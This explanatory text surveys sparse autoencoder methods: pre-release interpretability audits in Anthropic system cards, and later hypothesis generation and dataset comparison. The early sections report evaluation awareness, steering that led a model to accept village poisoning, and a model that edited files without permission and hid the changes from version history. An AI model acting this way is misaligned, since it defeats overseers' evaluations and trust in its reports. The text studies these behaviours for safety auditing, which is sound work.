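A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had paused its basic SAE research earlier that year.

The main concern was evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. During training, Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to say that a scenario looked like a test. After saying this, models rarely do anything harmful, so the tests might make a model look safer than it would be in real use. Researchers could discard answers that mention a test, but a model might also recognise a test without saying so.

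Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model, then compared the features' average activations in an early version and the final one. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on tests of misaligned behaviour. The "fake or suspicious content" feature increased most on two of the test sets. On a set of blackmail scenarios, a feature for machine-generated text increased most, followed by one for discussions of AI safety.

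These lists needed a lot of interpretation. Alongside features for fake content, they included features for colons in data files, C# code and fragments of words. None of the labels mentioned the model being tested, so the researchers had to connect fake content to evaluation awareness themselves. They had also labeled the most important features by hand.

To find out whether these features affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from them. The researchers used the four features they had found most relevant and six others chosen less systematically. They also made four directions, each by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from those on another. For one direction, the two prompts differed only in whether they introduced a "fictional" or a "real" scenario.

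| Test set | Normal replies that mentioned a test | Normal rate of misaligned actions | Rate when steered away from one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the artificial scenarios, every direction made the model less likely to mention a test, but only some led to misaligned actions. Steering away from ten random SAE features reduced mentions of a test less and caused no misaligned actions. This control matters because a strong enough push in any direction might have damaged the model's judgement. The sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on only one or a few of 50 scenarios.

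The researchers also tried steering in longer audits, where another model set up the scenario. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine and learned that the mine's waste was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When the researchers steered it away from "fake or suspicious content", it kept production going and treated the poisoning as an acceptable trade-off.

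Simple directions had much the same effect as SAE features. Two directions in particular increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the audits. One was an SAE feature, and the other came from the "fictional" and "real" prompts, so it needed only two sentences and no SAE. A separate method, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores, also made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often.

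The comparison of features still suggested that the model's internal representation of artificial scenarios had grown stronger during training. Anthropic says that this finding and the increase in explicit mentions together led it to make evaluation awareness the main focus of the audit. There is no sign that the features also influenced the company's choice of safety level for the model, which it explains by citing tests of dangerous capabilities.

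Other evidence suggests that these features explain only a small part of the model's normal behaviour. Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features predicted which of these answers were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions about 11% of the time on the artificial scenarios without steering.

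If the "fake or suspicious content" feature also represented ethical behaviour, steering away from it would make the model behave worse even if evaluation awareness played no role. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the features' example texts nor the prompt pairs refer to ethics, but can't rule it out. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strengths case by case, and says a more systematic method would make the results more convincing.

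The company found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. This is only weak evidence that the model had no such tendencies, because an SAE can miss a lot and many labels on the lists were vague. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own result.

### Later system cards and newer tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, again includes a comparison of internal features and an experiment on inhibiting evaluation awareness. The company also monitored features to investigate isolated cases in which the model had left out concerning information, including information about Anthropic. Behavioural tests had already found these cases, so the features could only help explain them.

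By February 2026, SAE features were one of several tools. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with three practical ways to investigate particular behaviours: SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which did better than SAEs in one of the *AuditBench* examples. Anthropic also examined emotion-related features when the model had difficulty reasoning. The tests as a whole showed an increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, but none serious enough to affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

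Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, also released in 2026, across many transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. According to *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the model's system card, an automated system used SAE features associated with reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

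Choosing which transcripts to read is a different job from finding one feature that explains a known behaviour. There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, so even imperfect features could help. If someone reads each flagged transcript, a false alarm takes up some of their time, but they may never see a case that the features miss. The detection results from 2025 suggest that linear probes would often flag a chosen concept better, but one SAE provides features for many concepts, including ones that nobody thought to monitor at the start.

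*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party summary, lists features such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic identified the important ones with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. Like OpenAI, which chose its ten features by steering, Anthropic gave more weight to a feature's effect than to its label.

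Some of these features were active during incidents that testers already knew about. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its changes out of the project's version history. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the relevant reasoning.

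The features add little to the evidence that the model hid its changes, because its actions already showed that. They are more informative about whether the model represented what it was doing as concealment or had just made a technical mistake. But a "concealment" feature that was also active on ordinary file management would be weak evidence about the model's intentions.

Anthropic has also developed a tool that replaces the list of features with written text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

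A written description could express a combination of ideas that no single SAE feature represents, and an investigator wouldn't have to guess how a dozen separate labels fit together. But training for good reconstruction has a similar weakness here, because a description could contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still get some details wrong. Nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so an investigator would still need to test the description against the model's behaviour.

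## Generating hypotheses from labelled text

Researchers often have a large collection of texts, each labelled with an outcome, such as the clicks on a headline or the party of the politician who gave a speech. They want to know what in the texts predicts the outcome. As in an auditing game, they can use SAE features to find candidate concepts that nobody named in advance, then test those concepts on held-out texts.

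*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, the best-known method of this kind. The same five researchers later wrote the position paper (Peng and colleagues) defending SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, and their defence relies partly on their own method.

### From headlines to hypotheses

Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines, ran thousands of experiments that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment and looked for what predicts which had the higher rate. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 for the final test.

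They turned each headline into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model that represents the meaning of the whole headline. They then trained a TopK SAE on these embeddings instead of on a language model's internal activations, so each feature has one value per headline. The researchers want to learn about the headlines, so the features don't have to reflect anything a model computes.

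An SAE can be tiny if it only has to cover the concepts in one dataset. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues combined an SAE of 256 features with one of 32, compared with the millions of features in Anthropic's SAEs. An SAE's size also affects how specific its features are. On restaurant reviews, a very small SAE might have one feature for price, while a slightly larger one might have separate features for high and low prices. Researchers can therefore partly control how features split by choosing the SAE's size.

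The second step picks out the features that predict the outcome. It uses the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\,\|y - Z\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds their feature values, and $\beta$ gives each feature a weight. The penalty pushes weights to zero, as it does with feature values in an SAE, and the method adjusts $\lambda$ until only 20 features have nonzero weights. For the headlines, $Z$ holds the difference between the two headlines' feature values, and a logistic version of the same regression predicts which one won.

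In the third step, GPT-4o writes three candidate labels for each of the 20 features, using ten headlines that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then applies the labels to 200 headlines, and the method keeps the label that best matches the feature's activity. One feature was highly active on a headline about people who rescued an injured dog and got a big surprise, and its label was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

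Finally, GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out headlines fit each of the 20 labels. One regression then predicts the winners from all 20 sets of marks. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses.

This last step doesn't use the SAE, so a hypothesis passes if its label describes something that predicts clicks, even if the feature mixes several concepts. When the feature predicts clicks but the label describes it badly, the hypothesis will probably fail.

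### Results and rival methods

Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses were significant on the headlines. Movva and colleagues measured the size of each effect with a separation score, which is the average outcome for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. For example, if headlines that mention surprise won 58% of the time and other headlines won 42%, the score would be 0.16.

Mentions of photography or images had the largest score, 0.26. On its own, though, this concept predicted winners with an AUC of only 0.51, as we would expect if few headlines contain it. References to surprise and to embarrassing situations both scored 0.16. Asking the reader a question scored −0.12, and describing something that helps a community scored −0.16.

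The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, then has a language model label its neurons and revise the labels. HypoGeniC shows a language model some labelled examples, asks for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples the first ones got wrong. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: the headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress labelled with the speaker's party.

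| | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant on headlines | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Significant on reviews | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Significant on speeches | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Predicting headline winners (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Predicting ratings (R²) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Predicting party (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
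| Time on speeches | 18 minutes | 15 hours | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| Cost on speeches | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 | $11.02 |

HypoGeniC had a slightly higher R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains, for the reviews, but Movva and colleagues point out that its strongest hypotheses nearly restate the task. One was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

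The number of significant hypotheses somewhat overstates how many different things HypotheSAEs found. Six of its 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern bad service or badly behaved staff. The regression distinguishes them statistically, partly because it uses 10,000 reviews, but a restaurant owner would probably count them as one or two findings. On the speeches, the hypothesis about discussing economic growth was significant with a separation score of only 0.01.

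Ratings by people outside the team are better evidence that the hypotheses were useful. Three computational social scientists rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and speeches without seeing them grouped by method. By majority vote, they found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and easy to interpret, compared with 7 from BERTopic, which came second.

The team also tested the methods on data with known answers. They labelled a Wikipedia article or a congressional bill as positive if it belonged to one of several chosen topics, then checked whether each method could name those topics. HypotheSAEs led on eight of nine measures. On the ninth, GPT-4o scored BERTopic's topic names for the bills as closer to the correct ones (0.88 compared with 0.78).

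HypotheSAEs is cheap because it calculates every feature's value for every text without a language model. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to check their hypotheses against all the training texts, so the researchers limited these two methods to 20,000 speeches, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000. BERTopic is still a reasonable choice on a tight budget, but a version of HypotheSAEs that writes one label per feature, without comparing candidates, cost only $0.15 on the speeches. It found 14 significant hypotheses, compared with 15 for the full version.

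### Adding to earlier research

Other researchers had already studied both the speeches and the headlines. One earlier study of the speeches listed 300 short phrases that distinguish Republicans from Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Of the 33 hypotheses, 28 were still significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses can also be easier to understand than the phrases. Democrats say "oil companies" more often than Republicans, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they are praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

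For the headlines, Batista and Ross used a language model to generate five hypotheses, which people then checked. These five predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. This shows that the earlier work missed a lot, although 20 hypotheses have an obvious advantage over five.

These hypotheses describe what predicts an outcome, which may differ from what causes it. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, so we can be confident that the winning headline attracted more clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or leave out more of the story. Testing whether mentioning surprise attracts clicks would require a new experiment with pairs of headlines that differ only in that respect.

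### What the SAE contributes

HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals in several ways, so its success alone doesn't show that the SAE helped. To test this, Movva and colleagues kept the rest of the method and replaced the SAE features with three alternatives: the individual numbers in the embedding, the embedding compressed to fewer numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), and a network with 20 hidden neurons trained to predict the outcome.

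| What the language model labelled | Significant out of 60 | Average predictive score | Average match between label and activity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Numbers in the embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| PCA components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| Neurons trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

F1 combines precision (the share of texts the label picks out that are right) with recall (the share of right texts that the label picks out). A score of 1 is perfect.

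This is the study's most direct evidence about how clean the features had to be. The SAE features were much easier to describe and led to at least 50% more significant hypotheses than any alternative. Although their labels fitted poorly, the alternatives still produced between 23 and 30, about as many as the three rival methods. Overall predictive performance barely differed. Movva and colleagues say that the alternatives tended to give generic hypotheses, while the SAE gave more specific ones. Cleaner features therefore gave more and better hypotheses, but the method still produced significant ones without them.

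### How much a label can lose

The researchers also proved a result, Proposition 3.1, about what happens when a label describes a feature imperfectly. Let $Z = 1$ when the feature is active on a text, and let $\hat{Z} = 1$ when the text contains the concept in the label. The outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. The separation scores, ignoring their sign, are

$$S(Z) = \big|E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\big|, \qquad S(\hat{Z}) = \big|E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\big|$$

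The method selects features using $Z$, but the researcher ends up with a hypothesis about $\hat{Z}$. The proposition limits the difference between the two scores:

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision here is the share of concept-containing texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of feature-activating texts that contain the concept. A low $\delta$ means the label describes the feature faithfully.

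Suppose there are 2,000 headlines, the feature is active on 100 of them, and the label also fits 100, but only 80 headlines are in both groups. Precision and recall are both 0.8, and the concept occurs in 5% of headlines, so

$$\delta = \frac{1 - 0.8}{0.95} \approx 0.21$$

In the worst case, the 20 headlines that the label misses all won and the 20 that it wrongly includes all lost. Suppose 60 of the 80 shared headlines won, along with half of the 1,880 outside both groups. The feature's headlines then won 80% of the time and the rest won 49.5%, a separation of 0.305. The label's headlines won 60% of the time and the rest won 50.5%, a separation of 0.095. The label's separation is 0.21 lower, exactly the limit. Most of the loss comes from swapping 20 winners for 20 losers in a group of 100, because the same swap barely changes the win rate among the other 1,900.

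A limit of 0.21 is not much use for this dataset. The 15 significant headline hypotheses had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26 in absolute value, and 14 of them were below 0.21. If a feature has a separation of 0.16 and its concept occurs in 5% of headlines, the proposition guarantees that the label has some predictive power only if precision and recall are both above about 0.85, and that it keeps at least half of the effect only if both are above about 0.92.

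A label can reach those figures only if the feature is active on nearly all the texts that contain some nameable concept and on few others. The guarantee therefore requires a nearly clean feature and a language model that describes it accurately.

### Fidelity in practice

The average F1 of 0.84 in the table above isn't the measure used in the proposition, so it doesn't show that the labels meet even the lower of these standards. Movva and colleagues calculated it on 100 texts that activated a feature strongly and 100 that activated it weakly, according to the preprint's appendix. Most texts in a real dataset don't activate a given feature at all, and the proposition also depends on how often the label wrongly fits those texts.

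The difference can be large. Suppose a label fits 84 of the 100 strong examples and 16 of the 100 weak ones, which gives an F1 of 0.84. In a full dataset where 5% of texts are strong examples, the label's precision is only 0.22 if it also fits 16% of all the other texts, but 0.82 if it fits 1% of them. The second figure may be more realistic, because weakly active texts are chosen to be difficult, but we can't tell from the F1 score which is right. The published figures therefore don't show that the guarantee applied to any of the 60 hypotheses.

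Results in the appendix confirm that better labels help. The researchers wrote ten labels for each of 20 features from the restaurant reviews, then compared each feature's best and worst labels by F1. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. On held-out reviews, the best labels together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, while the worst explained 61%. The better label was more predictive for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the better label mentioned disputes about bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variation, while the worse label described the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint and explained almost none.

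Even the worst labels together did about as well as NLParam's hypotheses, which explained 58%. Real labelling errors are usually less harmful than the proposition's worst case, because the texts that a label misses or wrongly includes don't all have the most damaging outcome.

The appendix also reports where predictive power was lost. On the speeches, all of the loss came from cutting the 4,096 features to 20, and none came from labelling. On the reviews, replacing feature values with labels reduced the explained variation by 6 percentage points. On the headlines, the biggest loss came before labelling. Predicting from all the SAE's features instead of the original embeddings lowered the AUC by 0.08. A larger SAE didn't help, possibly because there were too few headlines to train it.

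Because the proposition guarantees so little here, validating the hypotheses depends mostly on the held-out test, which rejected 15 of the 60. The test can't recover a good hypothesis that a bad label has hidden, so unclean features and poor labels mainly make the researcher miss discoveries. The test also depends on GPT-4o-mini applying each label correctly, which is a weakness when a label is vague.

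### What people prefer in chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, adapted the method to find out what people prefer in an answer. For each of seven datasets, they trained an SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair.

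GPT-5 wrote the labels, and GPT-5 mini checked each one by judging which answer in a new pair showed the concept more. The researchers discarded labels that did not correlate significantly with the feature's values. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for the answer's length.

The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, whose predictions come without reasons. As an independent check, the researchers compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active on the corresponding pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of inactive features.

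Some findings matter for safety. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters often chose the answer that complied. By contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets may be training a model on contradictory signals.

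Another finding shows why someone has to read the texts behind a label. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. Movva and colleagues describe feature labels as only a starting point for this kind of investigation.

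They also used the refusal feature directly to correct the LMArena data, swapping the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs on which it was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. The feature had to be accurate on the pairs that activated it most strongly, because each false positive would reverse a legitimate vote. It could miss many bad votes, since the reward model improved without all of them being corrected. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could also have asked a language model to find the refusals, as they did for a related check.

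### Patterns that reflect something else

A feature can predict an outcome for reasons that don't interest the researcher. In the HypotheSAEs results, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so this probably reflects who was running the proceedings rather than a difference in political views. A cleaner feature wouldn't fix this, because this one is already precise.

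*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) lets the researcher specify other variables to account for, such as a text's topic or date. The paper cites an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party because some states have much more public land than others. Its method changes only the step that selects features.

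One version subtracts group averages before running the lasso. If text $i$ belongs to group $g$, such as a state, then

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - \bar{z}_g, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_g$$

Suppose politicians from western states talk about parks more often and are more often Republican, but within each state the two parties mention parks equally often. The raw data would then link parks to Republicans. Subtracting each state's average removes this link, because it compares each speech only with the average for its own state. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups, so that large groups don't determine which features it selects.

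This doesn't work if a pattern reverses between groups. If one party talked about a subject more than the other before 2011 and less afterwards, the two differences could cancel out. Xu and colleagues therefore add variables to the regression, each the product of a feature and the group variable. The lasso can then select a feature that matters in only one period or works in opposite directions in the two periods.

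They tested both versions on collections of congressional bills with known differences. One test was to find three differences within social policy, such as one collection having bills on mental health where the other had bills on the drug industry. The researchers made social policy increasingly rare in the first collection and common in the second, so that the difference in overall topics hid these three differences. The F1 scores below measure how closely the hypotheses matched the correct answers.

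| Method | Social policy equally common | Moderate imbalance | Strong imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, group averages subtracted and small groups weighted | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| SAE features, ordinary lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Language model told about the groups | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| Language model not told about the groups | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 |
| Random choice | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 |

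With any imbalance, the ordinary lasso did no better than a random choice at finding the intended differences, because it selected whatever separated the two collections most clearly, and that was no longer what the researcher wanted to find. In a second test, where the differences reversed over time, only the version with multiplied variables recovered them.

On real speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses from the new methods as more useful than those that only the ordinary method found. All the methods used the same SAE, so choosing the right comparison mattered a great deal even without cleaner features.

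### Newer language models

The comparison between HypotheSAEs and its rivals used language models from 2024 and was not quite equal. HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to write its labels, while HypoGeniC used its default, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, to propose and check its hypotheses. Movva and colleagues argued that prompting methods struggle because a language model can read and reason about only a few examples at a time. Newer models can handle far more text, which weakens this objection.

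Better models help the SAE methods too. Movva and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not improve its labels, but they thought reasoning models might do better. The preference study used GPT-5 for its labels and found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, a prompting method. It also found LMArena's harmful preferences, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

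The results on the bills are more mixed. When social policy was equally common in both collections, a language model that knew the groups scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE method (0.410 compared with 0.394). It did much worse when the relevant texts were rare, which suggests that the SAE methods benefit from using every text in the selection step. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge how similar the hypotheses were to the correct answers. None of these results show how well a current frontier model would do if it read thousands of labelled headlines directly.

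### Testing thousands of concepts at once

HypotheSAEs needs enough text to train an SAE, and it tests only the features that pass its selection step. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) proposes an approach for smaller studies, such as an economics experiment with a few hundred written answers. It uses an SAE already trained on a language model's activations and records, for each answer, whether each of roughly 10,000 features was active at all.

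Suppose half of the participants received some information before they wrote their answers. The researcher compares how often each feature was active in the two groups' answers. With 10,000 comparisons and the usual threshold of 0.05, about 500 would look significant by chance even if the information had no effect. Dividing the threshold by 10,000 would solve this but would also hide many real effects.

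Carlson instead limits the chance of making several mistakes. If $V$ is the number of false discoveries, the researcher chooses $k$ and $\alpha$, and the procedure ensures that in large samples

$$\Pr(V \ge k) \le \alpha$$

With $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more false discoveries. Allowing a few mistakes makes it easier to detect real effects. Carlson proves that the guarantee can hold even with far more features than texts. The procedure also leaves the researcher few choices, which reduces the temptation to try different measurements until one gives the desired result. Applied to three recent economics studies, it reproduced some of their findings, refined others and made new ones.

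How clean the features must be depends on whether they are labelled before or after testing. Movva and colleagues label a feature first and then test the label, so their significance test applies to the label's English wording. Carlson tests the feature before labelling it, so the guarantee covers only the feature's activity. If a feature responds to both politics and sport, and the information made people write more about sport, the test could correctly find an effect but the feature could still be labelled "mentions of politics".

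Carlson deals with this by scoring each label on answers set aside for the purpose. A language model writes the labels from the study's own texts, because the labels that come with public SAEs usually fit new kinds of text poorly. A label with a good score can still misdescribe the effect if it fits most of the feature's activity but the effect came from the rest. To check the claim as worded in English, a researcher could have people or a language model mark new answers for the concept, then compare the two groups again without the SAE.

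## Comparing datasets and model outputs

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict, such as clicks or a speaker's party. Researchers often have only the texts and want to know how two collections differ or whether one contains an odd pattern. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to answer such questions, mainly about chatbots' answers and training data.

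### One list of properties per text

Most of the SAEs in earlier sections were trained on the model under study. Jiang and colleagues instead pass every text through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, no matter who or what wrote it. They use a public SAE from Goodfire with 65,536 features, 61,521 of which already had labels.

A feature has a separate value at each token. To describe a whole text $d$, the researchers keep each feature's highest value:

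$$v_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} z_{i,t}$$

If a feature for apologies has the values 0, 0, 3.1 and 0.4 on a four-token reply, its value for the reply is 3.1, the highest of the four. For several tasks, the researchers record only whether a feature's value for the text is above zero, which turns each text into a checklist of tens of thousands of properties. The checklist does not show how often a property occurs, so one apology counts the same as twenty. But the researchers need to compute it only once per text and can reuse it for any number of comparisons.

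### Finding differences

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in which each feature is active, subtract one share from the other, and look at the features with the largest differences. When they compare one model with several others, they subtract the highest share among the others, so a feature ranks highly only if it is more common in that model's outputs than in any other model's.

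Subtracting a feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in another can reveal a real difference even if the feature is imperfect. Suppose 40% of one model's answers and 10% of another's contain tables, and a feature misses half of them. The feature will fire on 20% and 5% of the answers, which is still a clear difference. False alarms that are equally common in both datasets largely cancel out. The comparison can mislead when the feature makes more mistakes on one dataset than on the other.

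The researchers first tested the method on known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and chatbot answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 then scored how well the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The features averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 instead read the two datasets and described the main difference in a sentence, it scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, so the SAE had no overall advantage.

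Some feature labels gave the answer directly, such as "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations". Others only hinted at it. For answers rewritten to be more organised, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content. The third was about the Qt software framework and technology terms starting with Q, according to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by the same team. The post concludes that people need to look at the texts as well as the labels.

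### What sets Grok-4 apart

For real comparisons between models, the researchers added steps to correct for faulty features. They had a language model relabel the top 200 features and combine the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, ignoring any feature whose description didn't fit its examples. A language model judge then checked every answer for each hypothesised property. The published differences therefore come from the judge's counts, and this check would normally catch a feature that pointed in the wrong direction.

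They compared each of three 2025 models, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with nine other leading models on 1,000 ordinary chat prompts. Grok-4 stood out for inviting further interaction, 46.3 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5. It also asked for context to clarify what the user meant 45.6 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs going in and out of a carton, but its final question was how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket in the setup and answered several possible versions of the question. GPT-OSS-120B stood out for its tables (38.1 points), and Gemini 2.5 Pro for opening with phrases such as "Of course!" (50.9 points).

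The rival methods had a language model compare the answers to each prompt, then either summarised or clustered the differences it listed. Their hypotheses had smaller average differences than the SAE's, and in the comparisons of many models, fewer of them passed the judge's check. But some of the main findings were the same. The clustering method also found Grok-4's invitations to continue, with a difference of 46.1 points, and GPT-OSS-120B's tables, with 34.6. Its hypothesis about Gemini 2.5 Pro's openings was vaguer than the SAE's, with a difference of only 13.1 points.

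The clearest advantage was cost, which Jiang and colleagues measured in tokens processed.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it was finetuned from | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash told that it is being evaluated or deployed, against no such message | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

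The SAE method uses roughly two to eight times fewer tokens than the competing methods. The saving is largest when comparing many models, because the competing methods have to process the answers again for every new comparison. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, since most of the SAE method's tokens go through a 70-billion-parameter model.

A description can still be wrong after these repairs, as the LLaVA-Next comparison shows. LLaVA-Next sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers, which the paper's main text calls nonsensical artefacts. The appendix describes what seems to be the same pattern as a tendency to appeal to common knowledge. The judge accepted that hypothesis with a difference of 15.9 points, so its approval doesn't guarantee a sensible interpretation.

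### Trends across OpenAI's models

Jiang and colleagues also looked for features that became more common with each successive model across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. After relabelling the top 50 and checking them with the judge, they found that each generation gave more nuanced explanations than the last and acknowledged trade-offs more. Starting with GPT-4.1, the models also offered personalised follow-up help.

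They then looked for prompt features and answer features whose links had grown stronger over time, which left about 70 pairs. They chose one pair, largely because it interested them. The prompt feature was about staying in character during role-play, and the answer feature was labelled as poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena. When they relabelled the answer feature using the models' answers, the label changed to personifying inanimate settings and objects.

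To test this, the researchers wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o and had the judge look for personified objects in the answers. The later models personified objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. The feature's original label would have led to a different hypothesis, but the feature still led the researchers to texts where they could see the pattern.

### Finding properties that occur together

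The same checklists can reveal unexpected correlations within a dataset. To measure how strongly two features go together, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of texts with each feature, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both, then

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The numerator compares how often the features co-occur with how often they would by chance. The denominator scales the result so that 1 means the features always co-occur, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they never co-occur.

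Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and 8 have both properties. If the properties were independent, we would expect the share of texts with both to be $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. The actual share is 0.008, which is 40 times higher, so the NPMI is $\log 40 / (-\log 0.008) = 3.69/4.83 \approx 0.76$.

The SAE has about two billion possible pairs of features, and most strong correlations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet". So the researchers keep pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have very different meanings. This filter relies on the labels, so two features for the same thing can look like a surprising discovery if they are badly labelled. The team reports that many candidates were false leads of this kind, or came from a single word that activated both features. Someone has to inspect the texts to tell these cases apart from real correlations.

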